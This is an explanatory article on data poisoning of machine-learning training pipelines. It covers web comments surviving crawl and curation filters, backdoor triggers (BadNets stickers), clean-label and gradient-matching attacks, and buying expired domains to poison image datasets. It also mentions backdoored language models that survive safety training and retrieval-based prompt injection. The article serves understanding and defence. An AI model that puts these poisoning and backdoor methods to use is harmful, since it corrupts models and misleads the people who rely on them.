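# Data poisoning of machine-learning training pipelines, and how red teams test data collection for it

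## What is data poisoning, and where in a training pipeline can it happen?

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect text, images or records, train a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit them, and then apply the model to new inputs. In data poisoning, an attacker targets the collection step, adding examples to the training data or altering existing ones so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because the developer unknowingly trains it on poisoned data that looks ordinary.

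Data poisoning is older than today's chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Both kinds of system learned from traffic or mail that strangers could send. Strangers can also write on the public web, and large language models learn from so much of it that nobody could read all their training data.

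### One document's way through the pipeline

The training pipeline runs from collecting data to training and retraining. An attacker could try to poison it by commenting on a blog post about buying a used car, dishonestly praising one manufacturer over another. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated how much outsiders' text gets through each stage by swapping comments in archived copies of pages, so no live site received any poison.

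At publication, the site's owner writes the post and decides who else may write on the page. Comments may be checked by a moderator or a spam filter, or not checked. The developer of a future model has no control over any of this. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment systems on 3.4%. An attacker can also own the page. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy a domain on such a list and replace its content.

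The next stage is the crawl, in which a program fetches pages and stores copies. The usual source is Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and gives the results away. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) names C4, The Pile, Dolma and FineWeb among the training corpora derived from it. An outsider cannot write to the archive, only to the pages, and the text is copied only if it is up when the crawler fetches the page. The crawler's operator decides which addresses to visit, and a site's owner can block the crawler, but neither checks what the comment claims. Paris et al. point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. They mean this as a limit on good data, but it also applies to poisoned data.

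Text extraction then strips menus, layout code and other non-content material from a stored page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures in Common Crawl, of which 58% were successful fetches that yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. The model's developer chooses the extraction tool, usually without considering security, but the choice determines which kinds of injected text survive this step. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not, because an advertisement's main content never appears in the plain text extracted from a crawler's copy of the page.

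Curation is the filtering, deduplication and quality scoring that developers apply before training. It is the first stage at which text is checked for fitness as training data, nearly always by software. Graf and colleagues ran their pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. Language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, which the team does not consider a significant difference. The filters therefore removed most of the poisoned pages, but mainly for reasons unrelated to the poison.

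*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers tools that people use against AI crawlers, including Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately faulty code. The StarCoder2 pipeline's filters passed 93.6% of that code, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of the sample. Prose-like junk was less likely to get through. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one installation of Nepenthes, a tool that lures crawlers into a maze of generated pages, but the researchers traced only one of them into the released FineWeb corpus. A tester therefore has to establish separately whether a crawler captured a page and whether that page entered a training set.

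The remaining data goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Outsiders cannot alter the data at this point, but an employee or a data supplier might be able to. Mistakes are expensive to fix after this stage, because removing the influence of a bad document may require retraining from the beginning.

Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and training it on human preferences. The datasets are far smaller and people check them more closely, but more people contribute to them directly. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately gather both kinds of data from many participants. Any of these participants could be the attacker.

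Clean post-training can also weaken poison introduced during pretraining. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on slanted comments and then fine-tuned them on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) kept about 40% of the slant, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. These models are very small by current standards. Relying on this effect in general would be risky, because other researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues have built backdoors that survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

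After deployment, an operator who trains the next version of a model on users' conversations, ratings or uploaded files opens the pipeline to the public a second time. An attacker can now watch the current model's responses and adjust. The conversations poison nothing unless they are used for training, because they don't change the model's parameters. The problem also affects systems other than chatbots. Industrial plants use detectors that learn what normal sensor readings look like, and engineers retrain them as the machinery ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later accepts the real attack.

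### What an attacker may want, know and control

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the failure the attacker wants to cause. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

An attacker who wants general damage poisons the data until the classifier generally confuses the two signs. Researchers call this an indiscriminate or availability attack, because it leaves legitimate users without a working system. The survey also covers "sponge" poisoning, which can have the same effect by making a model slow rather than inaccurate.

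A targeted attack is meant to make a model fail on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might work on every sign except the stop sign at one junction, which it classifies as a speed limit sign.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the classifier misreads any stop sign with a certain sticker and reads all other stop signs correctly.

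An attacker can also poison a language model to give slanted opinions, which is hardly possible with a sign classifier. The used-car comment is an example. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one of two rival companies, with pairs such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna. The attack doesn't need a trigger, and no individual answer has to be false. The attacker wants to influence the people who will later ask the model for advice.

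Stealing information is a less developed aim of poisoning. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack that violated privacy. Three years later, Vassilev and colleagues cited research in which poisoning made it easier to infer facts about a training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

An attacker may know everything about the target or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings. In a black-box attack, they have at most the access of an ordinary user, and gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without inside knowledge can sometimes train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against that model, and rely on it also working against the real target. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst case. This is the right choice for testing a defence,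 but the results are a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed in practice.

The attacker's control over the data matters more. An insider or a supplier may be able to add examples, alter existing ones and change labels, which are the answers that accompany examples in supervised training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs, or both. Changing labels is the simplest, but a person who looks at a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will notice the error. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk by making only small changes to the input, so that every label still looks correct to a human checker. Often the attacker can't set the labels anyway. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method will decide its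 label.

Pretraining text has no separate labels. The model learns to predict each piece of text from what precedes it, so whoever writes the text also writes what the model is trained to predict.

Graf and colleagues assume the weakest kind of attacker, an ordinary web user who can publish text but has no access to the developer's code, data or model, and cannot know which pages a crawler will visit. Almost anyone could be this attacker, and they could still download publicly released filters and test a text on them before publishing it.

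A backdoor also works only if its trigger appears in an input after deployment. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, the attacker has to attach it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore describe backdoor attacks as the only kind that needs control of both training and test data. This seems too strict for language models. If the trigger is the name of a product or a politician, ordinary users will type it themselves.

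### Counting the poison and measuring its effect

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison rate is their share of the whole. A count of 250 documents is a rate of 0.025% in a corpus of a million documents and 0.000025% in a corpus of a billion. Graf and colleagues, citing earlier experiments by Souly and others, report that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of model or dataset size. When an attack needs only a fixed count, a larger corpus doesn't make it harder, as it would if the attack needed a fixed rate.

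A poisoning rate also needs a unit, such as documents or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The planted comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words. On a 750-word page, a comment of that length is a twentieth of the text, but the whole page counts as a poisoned document. A rate of 0.1% by documents would then be roughly 0.005% by tokens. What counts as a low rate has also changed. Cinà and colleagues, who mostly reviewed image classifiers, put anything up to 10% of the training set in their lowest band, while the highest rate that Graf and colleagues tried was 0.1% of tokens.

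Neither number should be confused with inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training set. For comments, the stages multiply out as follows:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of crawled pages would accept a comment that ends up in the corpus. The amount of poison depends on how many pages the attacker tries to comment on.

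Three measures describe how the poison affects the finished model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester shows the sign classifier 200 stop signs with the sticker and it classifies 180 as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. Testers need to compare this rate with the rate for a model trained on clean data, which may also misclassify a few stickered signs.

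Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. Poisoning that damages the model's overall performance lowers this accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues expect routine performance monitoring to catch most such attacks. A well-made backdoor barely changes it, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the capacity of deep networks to memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse at everything else. A good score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

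The third measure is accuracy on inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, such as stop signs with a sticker of another colour or sentences with a phrase close to the trigger phrase. High accuracy on these inputs means the backdoor is narrow, and a tester is unlikely to find it by chance. Users and testers are more likely to notice the bad behaviour if it also appears on these similar inputs, which lowers the accuracy.

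These measures work poorly for a slanted opinion, because it has no trigger and often no correct answer. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 prompts for each pair of companies, each with a completion in favour of one company, and used 40 of them as poison. For the other 20, they compared the probability the model assigned to the favourable completion with the probability it assigned to the same completion with the names swapped. A score of 100% means that the completion favouring the attacker's company was more probable every time.

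### Where poisoning ends and other attacks begin

NIST's current classification of attacks is the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues), voluntary guidance meant to give security specialists and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary. AI 100-2 classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses "poisoning" for any attack during training, and distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model itself.

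| NIST class | Identifier | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning that damages availability | NISTAML.013 | Training data, to degrade the model in general |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Training inputs, without control of their labels |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Training data, to cause errors on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023; clean-label form NISTAML.021 | Training data, and later the input that carries the trigger |
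| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 | The model's parameters, or components from a supplier |
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | An input to a finished model |
| Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | The user's own prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | A document or other resource that the model reads while in use |

The index in Vassilev and colleagues has no separate class for slanted opinions. The closest match is data poisoning of generative systems, which it lists as a violation of both integrity and availability. The section headings are a safer source for the identifiers, because NIST reported an error in June 2025 on page x, where the index begins.

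Label noise is not in the table because it is not an attack. Tired annotators and faulty scripts produce wrong labels by accident, and NIST excludes non-adversarial failures from its scope. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that flipping labels at random can do far less damage than flipping well-chosen ones, so a pipeline that tolerates a few per cent of honest mistakes may not tolerate the same amount of poison.

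Adversarial examples, which NIST classes as evasion attacks, are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a trained model. They can work even when the training data is clean. Prompt injection also leaves the model unchanged. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a command hidden in an email or web page can pass for one from the user.

Poisoned retrieval sources are the easiest case to misclassify. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and answer from them. Researchers call it "knowledge base poisoning" when an attacker plants a document in that collection, but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection because no training takes place. The same comment on a car blog can do harm in both ways if one company's crawler collects it for training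 and another company's chatbot reads it live. Deleting the comment and clearing stored copies fixes the problem for the chatbot that reads it live, but the model trained on it remains affected until someone retrains it.

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights (its parameters) without using any bad data. One way is to alter a model directly and offer it for download. Another is possible in federated learning, where participants each train on their own data and send in updates, because a participant can submit a malicious update. Either attack may produce a backdoor that looks exactly like one from poisoned data, so testing only the finished model may not reveal which method the attacker used.

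Testing terms overlap in a similar way. Red teaming is a structured effort in which authorised people act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses. Adversarial testing is the broader practice of giving a system inputs or data designed to make it fail. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems, such as the storage that holds a training set, to find out what an intruder could reach. Auditing compares records and practices with a stated standard, such as a requirement that every dataset in a training run have a documented origin.

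## How can a few bad examples change what a model learns?

A very simple spam filter shows the effect. It gives each message a score and marks anything above a threshold as spam. To train it, the designer sets the threshold midway between the average score of the legitimate messages and the average score of the spam. If the training data consists of 100 legitimate messages that all score 2 and 100 spam messages that all score 8, the threshold is 5.

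Suppose an attacker adds ten messages that score 20 but carry the label "legitimate". The average for legitimate messages rises, and the threshold moves up with it:

$$\frac{100 \times 2 + 10 \times 20}{110} \approx 3.64, \qquad \frac{3.64 + 8}{2} \approx 5.82$$

A spam message that scores 5.5 now reaches the inbox. The ten poisoned messages make up about 4.8% of the 210 messages. The filter still classifies all 200 original messages correctly, so a check against ordinary mail would not reveal the poisoning. It also classifies the ten poisoned messages as spam, contrary to their labels, but the attack still works because they only needed to count towards the average.

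A single message that scored about 167 would move the threshold just as far, because one extreme value can shift an average by any amount. Attackers can rarely use such extreme values, since most real inputs have a fixed range. Pixel brightness, for example, usually runs from 0 to 255. If the filter's scores were capped at 10, ten mislabelled messages with that score would move the threshold only to 5.36.

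### Why random mistakes do less damage

Training data nearly always contains some wrong labels, and most models still work despite them. Suppose annotators mislabel ten legitimate messages as spam and ten spam messages as legitimate. The legitimate average rises from 2 to 2.6 and the spam average falls from 8 to 7.4, so the threshold, which is their midpoint, stays at 5. The two kinds of error cancel out, whereas the attacker's ten messages all move the threshold in the same direction.

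Something similar happens in much larger models, which developers usually train by gradient descent. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter so that the model does slightly better on that example. The program averages the gradients over a batch of examples and takes a small step. If 100 bad examples push the parameters in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel, and their sum is only about ten times (the square root of 100) as large as a single push. If all 100 push in the same direction, the sum is 100 times as large.

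Random label errors don't cancel out if they fall mostly on one class. In a two-class task, flipping half of all labels at random leaves no relationship between inputs and labels for the model to learn.

Label flipping is a deliberate version of the annotators' mistake. The attacker changes only the messages' labels. Relabelling ten of the spam messages as legitimate would move the threshold to 5.27. It doesn't matter which ten the attacker picks in this example, but in real datasets some messages affect the model much more than others. Cinà and colleagues describe finding the best set of labels to flip as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it exactly for large datasets, so researchers have developed approximations.

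### Two problems, one inside the other

Researchers describe poisoning as a two-level optimisation. The attacker chooses some data, the learner trains a model on it, and the attacker scores the result. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Cinà and colleagues use:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(V, \theta^\star(\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta\big)$$

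The right-hand side describes ordinary training. $D$ is the clean training data, $D_p^{\delta}$ is the poisoned data, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which is high when the model fits its training data badly. The learner looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize this loss. The loss covers both clean and poisoned examples because the learner can't tell them apart.

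The left-hand side describes the attacker's goal, which is to make $L$ as large as possible. $L$ is the trained model's loss on $V$, a set of clean examples that the attacker has kept aside. $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes to the examples they control. They can choose any $\delta$ in $\Delta$, the set of changes they can make without being caught, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a few brightness levels.

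In the spam example, $\delta$ is the choice of scores for the ten added messages and $\theta$ is the threshold. The attacker can solve the problem by hand, because one line of arithmetic gives the threshold for any choice of scores.

The formula above describes an attack meant to cause general damage. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the model's loss on a few chosen inputs, measured against the wrong label they want. They usually add a term that keeps the loss on ordinary inputs low, so that nobody notices. A backdoor attack has the same form, except that the chosen inputs carry the trigger.

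Solving the problem exactly for a deep network takes far too much computation. No formula gives $\theta^\star$, so the attacker has to train a whole network to score a single choice of poison. To improve the poison systematically, the attacker would also have to calculate how a small change in one image affects every later step of training. Early attempts did so badly that one group of researchers concluded that neural networks were harder to poison than other kinds of model. *MetaPoison* (2020) introduced an approximation that covers only the next few training steps, and used it to carry out the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch, meaning from random starting parameters.

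The approximation still required a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that it took the equivalent of roughly 8,900 passes through the training data for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, they estimated more than 500 days on a graphics processor. Most practical attacks therefore replace the exact problem with an easier one.

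### Moving a classifier's boundary with one point

Support vector machines, a kind of classifier that was popular before deep learning, are much easier to attack in this way. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes with a wide margin on both sides. Most training points lie well outside the margin and don't affect the boundary. Its position depends on the few points that lie on the margin's edge, inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The boundary also satisfies known equations, so an attacker can calculate how it will shift when one of these points moves slightly.

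In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier by copying a training example, giving the copy the wrong label, and moving it in small steps in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of examples. After each step, they retrained the support vector machine with the altered copy and recalculated the direction.

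The attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per run. In the example runs, a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less damage. The alterations also made the images look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

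One image added to 100 is a poison rate of about 1%, but in such a small training set any single image matters. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with random selections of data and more poisoned points, the error rose steadily with the amount of poison and varied a lot from run to run. The attacker in these experiments knew the exact training data, which they call "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. They also acknowledge the limitation that the attacker must control the label of the added point.

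Researchers have found it much harder to cause general damage to deep networks. Cinà and colleagues describe clean-label attacks that reduce a deep network's accuracy, but only when the attacker alters a large part of the training set. In 2022 they considered it an open question whether such attacks were a practical threat.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, report the first attack that reduces a neural network to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. Their attacker, however, knows the model's parameters throughout training and makes new poison at every step. A malicious participant in a shared training project might have nearly this much access and control, but someone who posts text or images on the web and waits for a crawler would not.

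### Why a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy intact

Backdoor attacks don't require such a search for the best poison. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the training images, added a small trigger to each copy, and gave the copies a label of their choice. Their first trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image of a handwritten digit, where the original images are always dark.

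A simplified model shows why this works. Suppose a classifier calculates a score

$$s = w \cdot x + v\,t$$

where $x$ is the ordinary content of the image, $w$ holds the weights for that content, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and $v$ is the weight on the trigger. In a clean image $t$ is 0, so $v$ has no effect on the score, and the image contributes nothing to the adjustment of $v$ during training. Only the poisoned images affect it. Training can keep increasing $v$ until the trigger overrides everything else in the image, and the classification of clean images doesn't change.

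The poisoned images also train the model to use the trigger. A poisoned 3 looks like any other 3 apart from the bright pixel, but it is labelled 7, so the pixel is the only feature that reliably explains the different label. Random labelling mistakes share no such feature, so a model can fit them only by memorising each one separately.

Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal network's, and sometimes lower. On triggered images, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The researchers examined the first layer of two backdoored networks and found filters dedicated to detecting the trigger, much like the separate weight $v$ in the simplified model.

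The team then tested photographs of American traffic signs, with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This time the early layers had no dedicated filters for the trigger, possibly because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, but groups of neurons in a later layer responded only to the trigger.

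The traffic-sign backdoors somewhat changed accuracy on clean images. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. With a flower as the trigger, accuracy on speed limit signs fell to 84.7%, but the average rose slightly, to 90.2%, so a tester who checked only the average would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

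The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When the researchers retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The same trigger lowered a comparable clean network's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

The attacker in these experiments is a dishonest supplier who trains the whole model. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who only contributes data could not do. They also report that the digit attack succeeded with "only 10%" of the training images poisoned, a large share by later standards. Another 2017 attack, by Chen and others, needed only about 50 poisoned examples, and experiments on language models have since used much lower poisoning rates.

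### Poison with correct labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, looked for an attack that a person checking the labels would not catch. Their method, feature collision, relies on the difference between what a person sees in an image and the features a network extracts from it.

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer uses these features to choose a class. The attacker starts with a target, say a particular photograph of a fish, which the model should mistake for a dog. They then take an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base image, and adjust it slightly until its features resemble those of the fish. The poisoned image $p$ is the solution to

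$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives an image's features, $t$ is the target and $b$ is the base image. The first term brings the poisoned image close to the fish in features, and the second keeps it close to the dog in appearance. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A human checker sees a dog and labels it correctly. To fit that label, the final layer moves its boundary so that this point falls on the dog side, and the fish photograph, which has nearly the same features, ends up there too.

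The team tested this on an already trained network, retraining only its final layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and a single poisoned image succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The attack's perfect success rate depended partly on the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible when someone adapts an existing network this way.

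A single poisoned image failed when training could change all the layers. The earlier layers learned to distinguish the poisoned image from the target, and the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class. The researchers then used 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. This succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the attacker wanted the label "dog". It worked better on unusual targets that were already hard for the network to classify. Even in these experiments, the network started from previously trained parameters rather than random ones.

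Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into their own attack framework, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and trained networks from scratch. The attack succeeded 52.5% of the time on a small six-layer network and 1.25% of the time on ResNet-18, a deeper and more typical design. They allowed larger changes to the images for the small network, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

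### Imitating the effect of a wrong label

The obvious way to make a model misclassify one photograph is to put that photograph in the training set with the wrong label. Gradient matching, the method in *Witches' Brew*, imitates the effect of doing this while every label remains correct. The attacker makes small changes to a group of images so that, together, they push the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled photograph would have done:

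$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(x^t, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i\big)$$

The left-hand side is the gradient for the target photograph $x^t$ with the attacker's label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The right-hand side is the average gradient of $P$ poisoned images, each with a small change $\Delta_i$ and its correct label $y_i$. Gradients vary greatly in size during training, so the attack matches only their direction, measured by the angle between the two sides. It calculates this angle on one trained network and needs only the poisoned images, so it takes much less computation than following the whole training run.

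Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two directions stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also brings the model closer to the attacker's goal. The alignment may not last, because the attacker aligns them for one set of parameters and the victim's model passes through many others. The team measured positive alignment throughout training on ResNet-18 but has not proved that this holds in general.

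In the main experiment, the attacker altered 0.05% of ImageNet's training images, at least 500 photographs, and changed no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on this data gave the target image the attacker's label 80% of the time. Producing the altered images took under four hours on a graphics processor. This was the first poisoning attack to make a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset misclassify a chosen image.

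### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

A practical objection to this research is that it gives attackers too much knowledge. Zhu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that researchers had demonstrated clean-label attacks only with complete knowledge of the victim's model. They proposed a version meant to work against unknown models. Researchers had also tested their attacks under conditions too different for a fair comparison.

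In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues built a common benchmark to deal with this. They found that an attack's success depended heavily on details of the test and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. The table gives success rates for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and 100 fixed attack scenarios. Geiping and colleagues, who invented gradient matching, added the results for that method. The attackers made their poison with ResNet-18, except in the last row, where they used two copies of each of the three designs.

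| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues' method) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Gradient matching, one model | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, six models | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Feature collision and the convex polytope method were at a disadvantage here because they were designed for networks whose feature layers stay nearly fixed. Their low scores mean that a developer who trains from scratch has much less to fear from them than the original figures suggest. The scores don't contradict the methods' earlier success with a retrained final layer.

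Gradient matching is more robust, but it also depends on what the attacker knows. Poison made with one network design worked only 8% of the time on another, VGG11, but 35% of the time when the attacker also used VGG11 to make it. An attacker who can guess a few likely designs may therefore not need to know the exact one.

Changes in training conditions can also make a poisoning attack less reliable. Many developers use data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops or mirrors images during training. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the gradient matching attack succeeded every time without augmentation and 32.5% of the time with it. When Geiping and colleagues applied similar random changes while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91.25%. An attacker who anticipates a training setting may therefore succeed even if that setting stops a published attack.

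The same team also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a model on uploaded data without revealing the model's design. They poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet and allowed much larger pixel changes than in the main experiment. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all of them. This is evidence that the attack can affect a system whose design the attacker doesn't know, but the test covered only one target photograph.

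Many targeted attacks have another weakness, which better knowledge of the model wouldn't fix, because they are designed for one specific image. Cinà and colleagues note that such an attack shouldn't be expected to work on other examples, even of the same class. This limitation matters for an attack on a camera, which will photograph its subject from a new angle and in different light each time. It matters less if the attacker can submit an exact file.

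The objection is strong when the attacker is an outsider who can only make small changes to correctly labelled images. It is weaker when the attacker also controls the label, because a simple backdoor requires no knowledge of the model's parameters and no heavy computation. Anyone whose text ends up in a language model's pretraining data effectively controls the label too. The low success rates of clean-label attacks on images are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could poison a language model.

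## How does hostile content get into data collected from the web?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves and measured its effect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could poison a dataset that people use. In a 2023 talk of the same name, Carlini contrasted some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks", and suggested that researchers had studied what an attack could do more often than whether anyone could carry it out.

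An outsider's main difficulty is knowing which pages to alter and when. The web has billions of pages, and someone who alters a few at random can't know whether a dataset's publisher will ever collect them. Carlini and colleagues noticed that publishers often reveal this information.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, published by the non-profit LAION, lists the addresses of over five billion images, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone training on them has to download each one from the site that hosts it. An attacker can read the list to find out which sites the images will be downloaded from.

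Other datasets, such as those from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, are snapshots. The publisher copies the content at a particular time, and every user downloads the same copy. The attacker needs to have the poison in place when the publisher makes the copy, which is easier if the publisher keeps to a schedule.

### When the content behind an address changes

The publisher of a list of image addresses sees the images as they are on the day of collection. Someone who downloads them two years later may get different content from the same addresses. Exploiting this difference is called split-view poisoning. Inspecting the list doesn't reveal the change, because the addresses stay the same.

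The simplest way to control what an address returns is to own its domain. Domain owners rent their names, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name and answer requests for the old images. The new owner doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because every later download will fetch whatever they put there. Criminals already buy expired domains, such as those of defunct banks, to exploit trust in the previous owner.

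Carlini and colleagues measured how many images an attacker could take over in ten datasets, of which three were older collections of celebrity faces and seven were sets of captioned images. They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups found no record. An expired domain counted as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often slow and expensive to buy, and ranked the rest by images per dollar.

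An attacker with $60 could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 or 70,000 images. For $1,000, Carlini and colleagues give a range of at least 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets. That range is probably too high, because the first version of their paper gives it for $10,000, and the table in the revised version lists 0.01% to 0.61% for $1,000. The difference hardly affects the argument, since earlier attacks on models trained on images and text had often needed only 0.01% of the data.

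Older datasets were easier to attack because more of their domains had expired, but a new dataset could also be vulnerable. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, 0.15% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $10,000. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains had expired during that time.

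The attack also requires that people still download the images. To check whether they do, the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for six months. They answered every image request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict measure, they recorded more than 800 downloads. Some of the people who downloaded the images may never have trained a model on them, so the number of models an attacker could have poisoned may be lower.

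A domain's new owner controls the image but not its caption, which stays fixed in the list. A clean-label attacker can't change the labels either, but here the image doesn't have to match the caption, because nobody checks billions of pairs by eye. The attacker can look for captions that already contain the right words and buy the domains that host their images.

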